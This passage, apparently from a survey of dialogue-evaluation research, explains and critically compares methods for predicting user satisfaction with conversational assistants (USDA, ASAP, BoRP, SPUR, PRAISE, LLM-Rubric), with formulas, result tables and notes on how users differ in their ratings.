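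In the parts of the conversations that most influenced its predictions, USDA associated satisfaction with sequences such as choosing an option and then saying thanks. It associated dissatisfaction with asking for alternatives twice in a row, or with asking for a human agent again after sending a different message in between. These patterns are plausible, but Deng and colleagues extracted them from the model's predictions, so they show what the model had learned and not necessarily what annoyed customers.

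### ASAP and the memory of earlier turns

USDA uses the order of the acts but doesn't estimate how satisfied the user was at earlier turns. Ye, Hu and Yilmaz (2023) added these estimates in their ASAP model, described in *Modeling User Satisfaction Dynamics in Dialogue via Hawkes Process*. A user who has received two bad answers may react differently to a mediocre third one than a user who has been happy so far.

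A Hawkes process is a model of events that make further events more likely, and researchers have used it for financial transactions, among other things. Its intensity, the rate at which events occur at time $t$, is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu(t) + \sum_{t_i < t} \psi(t - t_i).$$

The background rate $\mu(t)$ is the event rate if there were no earlier events. Each earlier event, at time $t_i$, adds an amount $\psi(t - t_i)$ to the total rate, and this amount usually shrinks as time passes.

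Suppose the events are moments of dissatisfaction, the background rate is 0.10, and $\psi(s) = 0.5e^{-s}$, with $s$ counted in turns. A bad answer at turn 2 raises the intensity at turn 3 to 0.28. If nothing else goes wrong, the intensity falls to 0.17 at turn 4 and 0.12 at turn 5, nearly back to the background rate. If the answer at turn 3 is also bad, the intensity at turn 4 is 0.35, because the effects of the two bad answers add up.

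ASAP changes this formula considerably. Each turn must get exactly one satisfaction label, so the intensities of the possible labels add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. For label $k$ at turn $t$,

$$\lambda_k(t) = \frac{\exp\big(f_k(a_k(t) + b_k(t))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(f_j(a_j(t) + b_j(t))\big)},$$

where $a_k(t)$ comes from the text of the conversation, $b_k(t)$ from the sequence of satisfaction estimates so far, and $f_k$ is a smooth function that keeps its output positive. A neural network learns $b_k(t)$ from data, so earlier dissatisfaction doesn't have to fade at a fixed rate, and a past event can make a label less likely as well as more likely. The real ratings of earlier turns are unknown when the model is in use, so it relies on its own estimates. An early mistake can therefore carry forward too.

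Both teams tested their models on the same four parts of the USS dataset. The table gives macro-F1 over the three labels, as a percentage.

| Dataset | BERT alone | USDA, with acts | ASAP, without acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | 45.9 | 50.6 | 55.0 |
| SGD | 53.7 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| JDDC | 59.5 | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| ReDial | 50.0 | 55.5 | 61.6 |

Much of USDA's advantage over BERT comes from its structure and its training on damaged conversations, not from dialogue acts. It already reached 48.9 on MultiWOZ without them. Acts can even hurt performance when there are too many kinds. JDDC has 236, and USDA did better there with its own clusters (64.0) than with the annotated acts.

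Ye and colleagues report a gain of 9.6 points on MultiWOZ, larger than the table shows, because they compared ASAP with their own rerun of USDA without acts. ASAP also did better than a version without the satisfaction sequence on both datasets they tried, so the sequence does help to predict these labels. It is less clear whether the sequence captures the user's mood. An annotator who has just given one turn a low score may be inclined to score the next one low too, and ASAP would benefit from this habit just as it would from a user's lingering annoyance.

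The labels also limit what either model can show about satisfaction. Deng and colleagues averaged the annotators' ratings and counted anything above 3 as satisfied and anything below 3 as dissatisfied. A turn rated 3, 3 and 4 therefore counts as satisfied, though two of the three annotators found it normal. This gives a much more even mix of labels than the final USS ratings, most of which are 3, but many labels then depend on one person's opinion. Both models also receive the user's reply to the answer, which the annotators hadn't seen when they rated the answer.

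USDA and ASAP are now mainly of historical interest. Both need thousands of labelled turns, and when Lin and colleagues trained them on only a few examples, they did worse than GPT-4 with a learned rubric. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that ASAP predicts the same satisfaction for everyone who has the same conversation.

### Reading a score from a language model's hidden states

BoRP, Alibaba's scoring system, again uses regression but takes its inputs from a large language model. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, containing information that the model uses to predict the next token. Sun and colleagues reasoned that hidden states would also contain a judgment of the conversation, which a regression could extract without having the model write anything.

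They give the model the same conversation twice, each time with instructions to score it. One prompt ends with the score 5 already filled in and the other with the score 1. They take the hidden state of the final token in each case and subtract:

$$v = h(\text{prompt ending in 5}) - h(\text{prompt ending in 1}).$$

Both prompts contain the spreadsheet, the formulas and the month of March, so most of the topic information in the two hidden states should cancel out. The remainder should depend on how well each score fits the conversation. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, $v$ has 5,120 numbers.

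Before training the regression, Sun and colleagues needed a rubric, and a good rubric needs examples of very good and very bad conversations. These are rare in ordinary traffic. The researchers noticed that $v$ tends to be longer for more satisfying conversations, and that conversations at both extremes lie further from the average $v$, which they call $c$. They combined the two observations in a polarization index:

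$$PI = \mathcal{Z}(\lVert v \rVert_2) \times \frac{\lVert v - c \rVert_1}{\mu_{\text{dist}}}.$$

The first factor is the length of $v$, in standard deviations above or below average. The second is its distance from $c$, divided by the average distance. If a conversation's $v$ is 1.5 standard deviations longer than average and twice as far from the centre as usual, its index is 3. If $v$ is 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average and equally far away, the index is −3. Ordinary conversations have an index near zero.

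The researchers gave a larger model, Qwen3-Max, three good cases and three bad ones from the two ends, and it compared them to draft a scale from 1 to 5. It repeated this with different sets of examples, then merged three drafts into one. People who knew the product reviewed the result and added their own rules.

| Score | What the user does, according to the finished rubric |
|---|---|
| 5 | Praises the answer strongly |
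| 4 | Asks a related follow-up, continues with similar tasks, or approves after a poor start |
| 3 | Expresses no view, or jumps between unrelated topics |
| 2 | Corrects the answer, repeats the question, or ends unhappily after a good start |
| 1 | Rejects the answer completely or insults the assistant |

Human experts then used this rubric to score BoRP's 700 training sessions. The rubric depends on the user's reactions, so it provides little basis for a score when there are none. In the spreadsheet conversation, the user corrects the first formula and leaves without comment when the second one works. The rubric's descriptions suggest a score of 2 or 3, although the user got what they wanted. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that BoRP may be less effective on single-turn conversations without explicit feedback.

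### From hidden states to a score

With 700 sessions and more than 5,000 numbers for each, an ordinary regression could fit the training scores perfectly and be useless on new conversations. BoRP uses partial least squares (PLS), which first reduces the inputs to a few combinations that are related to the score. If $X$ contains the inputs and $y$ the experts' scores, the first combination uses the weights

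$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw,\, y).$$

PLS then removes what this combination has accounted for and finds the next one. BoRP stops at five combinations and predicts the score from those. Principal component analysis (PCA), a more common way to reduce the number of inputs, chooses the combinations that vary most between conversations, whether or not they are related to satisfaction. When the researchers used PCA instead, agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.80 to 0.55. They explain that the largest differences between hidden states often reflect the topic, which suggests that subtracting the two prompts doesn't remove the topic as completely as they intended.

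Most sessions have middling scores, so a model trained on an unadjusted sample can do fairly well by always predicting a score near the middle. Sun and colleagues therefore trained BoRP on fewer typical sessions and more unusual ones, judging how typical a session was by its distance from the centre. Without this step, alpha was only 0.62. Pearson correlation fell less, from 0.81 to 0.69, which fits their explanation that the model's scores had bunched towards the middle, since a narrower range does not in itself lower correlation.

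BoRP also produces a warning when a score may be wrong. The researchers train one regression on the final layer, layer 40, and another on layer 15, and measure the gap between their scores:

$$\mathcal{U} = |S_{40} - S_{15}|.$$

If the final layer scores a session 4.2 and the earlier one scores it 2.4, a developer might send the session to a person because of the 1.8-point gap. In a test, the typical error was about 0.65 points when the two layers agreed and clearly larger when the gap exceeded 1.5. However, the test used HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators rate answers for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, so it doesn't establish that a large gap signals errors in satisfaction scores. The layers can also agree on a wrong score, for instance when a satisfied user leaves without comment.

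### BoRP's accuracy and cost

Sun and colleagues compared BoRP with language models that generated a written score from the conversation and the rubric. They tried three prompts for each general-purpose model and kept the best. They divided the 700 sessions into five parts and tested BoRP on each part after training it on the other four.

| Method | Language model | Alpha | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
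| BoRP | Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| BoRP | Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| BoRP | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Written score | Qwen3-Max | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Written score | Qwen3-14B | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Written score | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Written score | M-Prometheus | 0.49 | 0.53 |

BoRP's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.62 for written scores from the same Qwen3-14B model. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information that the written score loses. However, BoRP had the advantage of learning from several hundred expert scores, while the prompted models had only the rubric. Rescaling the prompted models' scores to match the experts' would not have raised their correlation, because rescaling leaves Pearson correlation unchanged. Showing the models some of the scored sessions might have helped.

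The researchers also emphasise that BoRP beats M-Prometheus, a judge that other researchers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B, by 0.20 when BoRP uses the same underlying model. But the original Qwen2.5-14B, when writing only a score, also beats M-Prometheus, so BoRP's lead of 0.12 over the original model is a fairer estimate of its advantage. M-Prometheus has to write an explanation before its score, and the original model's alpha was only 0.25 when it had to do the same.

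Speed is the stronger argument for BoRP. The 8B version generates no text and processes the part of the input that its prompts share just once. It scores 57,800 sessions an hour on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At $2 an hour, 100,000 sessions cost $3.46, which Sun and colleagues round up to $4. They put the cost of Qwen3-Max at $124, but this covers only input. Including output, the cost is about $160 based on their prices and token counts. The 8B version therefore matches Qwen3-Max's alpha of 0.73 at less than a thirtieth of the cost. The $4 estimate doesn't apply to the 14B version, which has an alpha of 0.80, and the estimates for BoRP and Qwen3-Max both exclude the experts' work.

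BoRP achieves part of the saving by keeping only the beginning and end of long conversations, which cuts the processing needed to read the text by about 64% without reducing agreement with the experts. That result is plausible when scorers use a rubric that rewards a good ending, but a user who struggled for ten turns before getting an answer may remember the struggle as well as the ending.

A team also needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out models available only through an outside company's interface. With that access, upgrading is simple. Sun and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, retrained the regression on the same 700 sessions, and raised alpha from 0.69 to 0.80. But a developer can't tell from BoRP's weights on thousands of hidden-state values why a conversation scored badly, whereas PARADISE's weights, such as 0.78 for repairs, are readable.

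All of BoRP's satisfaction results use the experts' scores as the criterion, and Sun and colleagues don't compare those scores with ratings from the people who had the conversations. The experts, the prompted models and BoRP all worked from the same rubric, which makes agreement easier. BoRP's alpha of 0.80 shows that it can apply the rubric much as a careful reader would. Its agreement with users could be considerably lower, as it was for the bus-call classifier that Ultes and colleagues trained on experts' ratings.

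## Language models that score conversations with learned rubrics

A language model drafted BoRP's rubric for Sun and colleagues. The rubric is easy to read, but BoRP calculates its score for a new conversation from thousands of hidden-state values, which are hard to interpret. SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), which Lin and colleagues developed at Microsoft, applies its rubric directly to each new conversation. GPT-4 drafts the rubric from conversations that users have rated, then checks each new conversation against every item, so a developer can see which items raised or lowered the score.

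### Learning the rubric

In the first step, GPT-4 reads one rated conversation at a time. If the user clicked thumbs-up, GPT-4 receives a prompt that includes this rating and must explain how the user expressed satisfaction. It can give up to three reasons, which must come from the text, or answer that it finds none. For conversations with a thumbs-down, the prompt is the same except that "dissatisfaction" replaces "satisfaction".

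GPT-4 is given the rating before it generates reasons for it, which may affect the reasons. In the spreadsheet conversation, the user writes "only the rows dated in March". GPT-4 might describe this as cooperating by clarifying the request if the user had clicked thumbs-up, but as having to correct the assistant if they had clicked thumbs-down. The finished rubric for Copilot lists polite correction of the assistant as a sign of satisfaction, and pointing out an error that the assistant never acknowledges as a sign of dissatisfaction.

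The second step condenses the reasons into a short list. They were too long for GPT-4 to read all at once, so Lin and colleagues divided them into batches of 100. GPT-4 writes a ten-item rubric from the first batch, then reads the second batch together with that rubric and writes a new one, and so on to the last batch. Reasons for satisfaction and dissatisfaction go through this process separately, which produces ten SAT items and ten DSAT items. Because only ten items survive each round, the process favours common reasons, and a rare but serious complaint could easily drop out. The finished items for Copilot were:

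| SAT: the user... | DSAT: the user... |
|---|---|
| Thanks or compliments the assistant | Repeats a request several times |
| Expresses positive emotions or opinions | Points out an error that the assistant doesn't acknowledge |
| Has a long and varied conversation | Uses a negative tone |
| Asks follow-up questions out of interest | Changes the topic abruptly |
| Expresses no negative emotion | Expects images, links or charts but gets none |
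| Accepts suggestions without resistance | Ignores the assistant's questions and suggestions |
| Shares personal details | Gets a vague or irrelevant answer |
| Requests tasks that suit the assistant | Gets a long, overwhelming answer |
| Corrects mistakes politely | Ends abruptly without getting what they asked for |
| Enjoys and learns from the answers | Expects a livelier, more personal answer |

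Some of these items overlap, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid overlap. For example, "Thanks, that's brilliant!" fits the first two SAT items, so it would count twice.

### Scoring a conversation

In the third step, GPT-4 receives a new conversation and all 20 items in a single prompt. It decides whether each item applies to the user's messages, using the assistant's answers only as context. An item that doesn't apply gets 0. One that does gets a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the behaviour is to affect the user's overall satisfaction. With $s_i$ for the SAT scores and $d_j$ for the DSAT scores, the result is

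$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i - \sum_{j=1}^{10} d_j,$$

which can range from −100 to 100.

Suppose a user thanks the assistant for a travel plan and asks a follow-up question about a museum. The assistant recommends going on Monday, when the museum is closed. The user points this out, gets the same advice, and has to repeat the request. GPT-4 might score gratitude 6, follow-up 3, errors 7 and repetition 5, so

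$$R = (6 + 3) - (7 + 5) = -3.$$

If the user stayed calm throughout, the SAT item for expressing no negative emotion would also apply. Scoring it 4 would raise $R$ to 1. Lin and colleagues don't state what value of $R$ separates SAT from DSAT, but if the boundary were zero, this one item would change the label.

Under the same item, GPT-4 may give points for satisfaction to a user who leaves in silence after a bad answer, because that user has expressed no negative emotion. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) evaluates coding agents using 24 features that language models drafted and experts revised. Features about the user's reaction, such as corrections and frustration, are undefined unless the user has written something after the agent finished, so silence doesn't count as a good sign.

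SPUR also weights evidence differently from PARADISE. Walker and colleagues estimated PARADISE's weights for success and repairs from users' ratings. In SPUR, GPT-4 sets the weight of each item separately in each conversation, and the method does not adjust those weights to match the ratings.

### SPUR's accuracy

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR with little training data. They used 400 Copilot conversations with thumbs ratings and about 60 to 85 conversations from each of the three annotated datasets. The table gives weighted F1 as a percentage.

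| Method | Copilot | MultiWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| Linear regression on embeddings | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| ASAP | 58.4 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4, hand-picked quality features | 57.7 | 38.1 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| Reward model | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
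| USDA | 47.3 | 35.3 | 61.3 | 48.3 |

SPUR has the highest score on all four datasets, but its lead varies widely. On Copilot, it beats a linear regression on text embeddings by only 2.1 points, and the regression needs no GPT-4 call for each conversation. On SGD, it beats a plain GPT-4 prompt by 0.7 points. The main text describes the scores as averages of five runs, but an appendix states that every experiment ran once. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs, so these two small leads could be due to the choice of training conversations. The leads over plain GPT-4 on Copilot (7.1 points) and ReDial (9.3) are more convincing.

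Accuracy on Copilot was 77.2% for SPUR and 73.7% for the plain prompt. Always predicting the more common label would probably do almost as well as the weaker methods. If that label made up 70% of the conversations, this approach would have an accuracy of 70% and a weighted F1 of about 58. ASAP and the prompt with hand-picked features both come very close to these figures, so they may have given nearly every conversation the same label.

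Using the hand-picked features from Alexa research by Bodigutla and colleagues as criteria made GPT-4 less accurate on every dataset than giving it no criteria. So did giving it two examples of rated conversations. Lin and colleagues explain that two examples cover too few kinds of conversation and bias GPT-4's decisions. SPUR's advantage therefore seems to come from summarising many rated conversations from the same service.

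The three annotated datasets are an easier test than they appear because of how Lin and colleagues converted ratings of turns into labels for conversations. If a conversation contained both satisfied and dissatisfied turns, they kept only the part before the first contradiction and labeled it with the first non-neutral rating. The spreadsheet conversation would be cut off before the second formula and labeled DSAT. The three datasets therefore include no conversations that recover from a bad start, though users often have them.

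Lin and colleagues also trained models on up to 90,000 Copilot conversations and tested them on 10,000 others. SPUR did best with the smallest training sets. With more data, the best model was a regression that combined the 20 rubric scores with a 1,536-number embedding of the conversation. It predicted users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings better than the embedding or the rubric alone, so GPT-4's rubric scores add information that a regression doesn't easily get from the embedding, and the 20 items leave out something useful for prediction. SPUR's performance is flat beyond 10,000 training conversations because the researchers found it too expensive to relearn the rubric from more.

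### Individual items and thumbs ratings

Each of the 20 items was significantly associated with thumbs ratings in a chi-square test, which checks whether an item appears more often with one rating than the other. All the SAT items scored higher on average in thumbs-up conversations, and all the DSAT items scored higher in thumbs-down conversations. This is a useful check on items that seem implausible at first, such as sharing personal details as a sign of satisfaction.

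In a dataset this large, even small differences can be statistically significant. If an item appeared in 11% of 20,000 liked conversations and 10% of 20,000 disliked ones, the difference would easily be significant, but the item would be almost worthless for judging a single conversation. Each item is also tested separately. Gratitude and positive feedback can both pass because they often appear in the same messages, so 20 significant items aren't 20 separate pieces of evidence.

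### Using a rubric on another service

To see whether a rubric transfers, Lin and colleagues scored each of the three annotated datasets with the Copilot rubric and then with a rubric learned from that dataset. The dataset-specific rubrics raised weighted F1 by 20.8% on MultiWOZ, 9.5% on SGD and 9.2% on ReDial, an average of 13%.

These gains also mean that a borrowed rubric can be worse than no rubric. The paper doesn't specify whether the percentages are relative or in points. If they are relative, GPT-4 with the Copilot rubric scored about 49 on MultiWOZ and 66 on SGD, below the 53.6 and 71.9 it reached without a rubric. If they are in points, the borrowed rubric did even worse. It matched or beat the prompt without a rubric only on ReDial.

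People ask Copilot all sorts of questions, and expecting a chart or enjoying a long conversation can affect how satisfied they are. The MultiWOZ rubric instead has items for failed bookings, false confirmations and having to settle for a less preferred option. Lin and colleagues count six of its satisfaction items and eight of its dissatisfaction items as new, though three of the dissatisfaction items have the same names as items in the Copilot rubric. A hotel-booking service would therefore need its own rated conversations, but fewer than 100 may be enough for a rubric that works better than the general one.

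Changing the language model can also affect a rubric's results. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge whether answers were accurate. Switching models changed the judges' leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9 points, although their accuracy usually changed little. The study didn't cover satisfaction, but if a team moved a SPUR rubric to a newer model, the typical value of $R$ would probably change, and the team would have to choose the boundary between SAT and DSAT again.

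### Copying GPT-4's item labels

Running GPT-4 on every Copilot conversation would cost too much, so Lin and colleagues trained cheaper classifiers that each detect one rubric item, such as gratitude. For each item, GPT-4 labeled a set of conversations, and they trained a logistic regression to predict the label from an embedding of the conversation.

| Detector | Gratitude, AUC | Negative feedback, AUC |
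|---|---|---|
| Regression on OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings | 0.975 | 0.916 |
| Regression on E5 embeddings | 0.957 | 0.888 |
| Off-the-shelf sentiment model | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The comparison with the sentiment model is further evidence that general sentiment is a poor substitute for the specific reactions in a rubric.

These figures measure how well a classifier copies GPT-4, not whether users were satisfied or whether GPT-4 recognised their gratitude and complaints correctly. In the expert check reported in *WildFeedback*, GPT-4o found only about half of the signs of dissatisfaction, and a perfect copy of a model with that weakness would miss the other half too. Lin and colleagues also distilled only the yes-or-no labels for two of the 20 items, and used the resulting two classifiers to compare written feedback with thumbs. It remains untested whether such classifiers could reproduce $R$, which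 also depends on the other 18 items and on GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10.

### PRAISE: criteria without a language model at scoring time

PRAISE, the method in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, also starts with criteria that a language model writes, but it tests each one before keeping it. Training repeats the following steps up to 50 times:

1. GPT-4 proposes five criteria, such as "User expresses gratitude". It sees which earlier criteria worked and which didn't. About one time in ten, the prompt asks for unconventional ideas, and this share doubles whenever progress stalls.
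2. GPT-3.5 writes five example messages for each criterion, such as "Thank you so much!"
3. An embedding model compares the examples with real user messages. The sum of the five similarities is the message's score for that criterion.
4. A logistic regression predicts SAT, neutral or DSAT from all the scores. A new criterion stays only if it improves predictions on separate validation data, and the method keeps at most 30 or 50 of the most influential ones.

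PRAISE needs only an embedding and the regression to score a new message, so it avoids SPUR's most computationally demanding step. When the embedding model compared each user message with the criterion itself instead of with example messages, macro-F1 was 2.4 points lower on SGD and 2.7 points lower on ReDial. This makes sense because "Thank you so much!" is closer to what users write than "User expresses gratitude" is.

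The researchers tested PRAISE on annotators' labels for single user messages from the USS dataset. The table gives macro-F1, as a percentage.

| Method | MultiWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAISE, up to 50 criteria | 57.3 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| ASAP | 54.9 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 43.8 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| SPUR | 36.4 | 32.1 | 42.3 |

PRAISE does slightly better than ASAP, but its 0.7-point lead on SGD is too small to mean much with about 900 test messages, and Ye and colleagues reported a higher score for ASAP on ReDial (61.6). The more useful result is that a simple regression on readable criteria can match a neural network that tracks satisfaction through the dialogue.

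SPUR's scores look very poor, but it wasn't designed for this task. Lin and colleagues built it to assign one of two labels to a whole conversation. The PRAISE researchers had it assign one of three labels to each message, counting values of $R$ within a certain distance of zero as neutral. They also trained PRAISE on thousands of labelled messages, whereas SPUR's appeal is that it needs few labelled examples. Still, a whole-conversation rubric seems hard to adapt to single turns. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between a SPUR-style judge's scores and users' own ratings of single answers.

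### LLM-Rubric: detailed questions and calibrated answers

SPUR and PRAISE mainly analyze what users write. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) use a language model to evaluate the assistant's responses. They wrote eight questions by hand about qualities such as naturalness, citations, repetition and conciseness, and a ninth about the user's overall satisfaction. GPT-3.5 answers each question in a separate prompt, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. The method records the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, which gives more information than a single score.

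A small neural network then converts these probabilities into a prediction of how a particular person would answer. In each layer, the weights are

$$W + W^a,$$

where $W$ is the same for everyone and $W^a$ belongs to person $a$. The network first learns to predict people's answers to all nine questions and then trains further on satisfaction alone. Its output is a probability $\hat{p}_a(y)$ for each rating $y$, and the predicted rating is their average:

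$$\hat{y}^a = \sum_{y=1}^{4} y\, \hat{p}_a(y).$$

If the network gives ratings 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.25, it predicts 2.95.

It predicts the ratings of professional annotators. For the training data, 24 of them read 250 synthetic dialogues about Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in which a language model played both user and assistant. Three annotators rated each dialogue, imagining that they were the user. For the main test, 13 of the same annotators talked to an assistant themselves and rated their own 223 conversations. These are immediate self-reports, but the annotators were working on assigned topics and had no problem of their own to solve. They also had to read the search results the assistant had used before rating a conversation. An ordinary user would rarely do this, and it probably made the annotators more critical of the assistant's sources.

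The results on those 223 conversations follow. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of a prediction error in rating points, with larger errors counting more.

| Method | RMSE | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every conversation | 0.82 | none |
| GPT-3.5's most likely answer about satisfaction | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Average of its possible answers | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same question, calibrated to each person | 0.78 | 0.21 |
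| All nine questions, calibrated to each person | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| All nine questions, calibrated to the group | 0.60 | 0.20 |

When asked directly about satisfaction, GPT-3.5 predicted ratings less accurately than always guessing the average. Calibrating to each person raised the correlation only to about 0.2. Adding the eight detailed questions reduced the error to roughly half that of a constant guess, and Hashemi and colleagues conclude that their method explains about three quarters of the variance in ratings.

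The correlations don't support that conclusion. A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to 12% of the variance. If both measures cover the same ratings, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{RMSE} \ge \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

The ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a method with a correlation of 0.35 can't have an RMSE below about 0.75, yet the published figure is 0.42. Calculating the correlation separately for each annotator could explain the gap, because it would leave out whatever the network had learned about who rates generously, but the version without personal calibration can't use such differences and has the same problem, with an RMSE of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.20. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the safer finding is that detailed questions improved the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.35. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may answer the direct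 question better.

Personal calibration requires ratings from each person. The annotators had rated an average of 31 synthetic dialogues, more than most users of a chat product ever rate. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a language model writes a separate rubric for each user of a role-playing chatbot, based on 50 answers the user has rated. The prompt includes the user's next message as evidence of what the rating meant, so the model can learn, for instance, whether a change of direction from this user is a complaint.

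### Does a readable rubric explain the score?

When a conversation loses seven points for errors and five for repetition, there is much stronger evidence that these problems explain the score than that they explain why the user was unhappy. A developer who sees the deductions may also assume the second.

SPUR's total does follow from its items, because it is a sum. This is a real advantage over a judge that fills in a rubric and then gives an overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to check such judges. With $f_{ij}$ for the judge's score on criterion $j$ in case $i$ and $o_i$ for its overall verdict, a regression finds the best-fitting weights in

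$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i.$$

A second version allows for nonlinear effects and interactions between criteria. The better version explained from 10% of the variance in the verdicts for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the unexplained variance may be random, but at 10%, one can learn almost nothing from the criterion scores about how the judge reached its verdict.

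For SPUR, the concern is the item scores rather than the total, because GPT-4 scores all 20 items in one prompt and its general impression of a conversation could affect each score. Psychologists call this a halo effect. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time by default, as Hashemi and colleagues do, but SPUR would then need 20 calls per conversation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in 12 models that graded essays. After statistical adjustment, a model's scores on different criteria still had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Human graders weren't clearly better. On two other sets of essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of two human graders. Nobody has published a similar test of SPUR, whose 20 scores may reflect far fewer than 20 separate judgments.

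The numbers on a scale can also influence a judge, independently of the descriptions attached to them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels, so that the best level had the lowest number, and then converted the scores back. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would give the same verdicts, apart from random variation between runs. The change affected every tested judge to some degree. SPUR's scores from 1 to 10 are probably more vulnerable than its yes-or-no decisions, because the prompt describes only the ends of that scale, as low and high.

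PRAISE's explanations have a different weakness, because a message can be similar to an example of a criterion without meeting the criterion. In one of the researchers' examples, an assistant offers to reserve concert tickets in New York and the user replies, "No, It needs to be near Seattle, WA." PRAISE correctly predicts DSAT and gives two reasons, each with a score of 0.99. The first is that the user declined with "No". The second is that the user requested additional information, which is false. The second score can still help the regression if users who send messages like this one tend to be dissatisfied, but a developer who took it literally would look for missing information instead of a wrong city.

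LLM-Rubric also shows that a question can help predict satisfaction without measuring what its wording describes. GPT-3.5's answers about whether a conversation had a suitable number of turns correlated at only 0.06 with the annotators' answers. Yet when Hashemi and colleagues removed the question, the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction fell from 0.35 to 0.16. The network seems to use GPT-3.5's answers as evidence of something other than the number of turns. A dashboard that listed this question as a reason for low satisfaction would therefore be misleading, even if the question improved the satisfaction estimate.

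No rubric covers everything that matters to users. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, describes this as a built-in limitation, since a list of criteria encourages judges to ignore whatever isn't on it, while a longer list creates more ways for criteria to interfere with each other. Hashemi and colleagues' data give some idea of how much a rubric misses. When they gave the network each annotator's own answers to the eight detailed questions, along with GPT-3.5's, the correlation with satisfaction rose to 0.72. That is a large improvement, but about half of the variance in satisfaction remains unexplained even with the person's own opinion on every criterion.

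The second claim, that the items are the reasons the user was unhappy, would need evidence from users. Copilot's users only clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, so Lin and colleagues couldn't compare GPT-4's reasons with theirs. A researcher could ask dissatisfied users what went wrong and check how often the highest-scoring DSAT item matched their answers. A developer could also fix the problem an item describes, for example by having the assistant acknowledge its errors, and test whether users' ratings improve.

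Without such tests, a rubric is most useful for finding conversations to read. Some items are easy to verify, such as whether the user repeated a request, and a team can reasonably act on these after reading a sample of the flagged conversations. Others require guessing what the user thought, such as whether they expected a livelier answer or found a long one overwhelming. A team should ask users before redesigning a product around these items.

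## Differences between users in what satisfies them and how they rate

SPUR and PRAISE apply the same criteria to every user, but people want different things and use rating scales differently. Suppose most people would give a travel plan a 5, but two travellers give it a 3. One wanted hotel prices, which the plan lacks. The other is content but rarely rates anything above 3. A classifier that predicts 3 for both gets the ratings right, but only the first traveller needs a better plan.

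### Preferences, rating habits and noise

A simple model separates these influences. The rating that user $u$ gives answer $i$ is

$$r_{ui} = \mu + q_i + b_u + p_{ui} + e_{ui},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $q_i$ is how much better or worse than average people in general find the answer, and $b_u$ is how generously this user rates. The term $p_{ui}$ is how well the answer suits this user in particular, and $e_{ui}$ is noise.

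Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, illustrates the first three terms with film ratings. If films average 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe rates 0.3 below average, the prediction for Joe is 3.9. A model of this kind, which also let users' scales and films' popularity change over time, had a typical error of 0.9555 stars. It predicted ratings almost as well as Netflix's own recommender, which had an error of 0.9514, without modelling which films suited which users. Koren points out that such a model cannot make personal recommendations, because it leaves out $p_{ui}$.

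Users differ in what satisfies them and in how they rate. In *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (2025), people who knew a topic well were more satisfied with a recommender that was direct and efficient, while people who knew less preferred one that explained more. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), the harshest programmer gave a "virtual assistant" an average of 1.5 on a five-point scale, and the most generous gave it 4.9. Some of that gap may be because some programmers had better conversations than others. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022) found that users with more agreeable personalities gave higher ratings.

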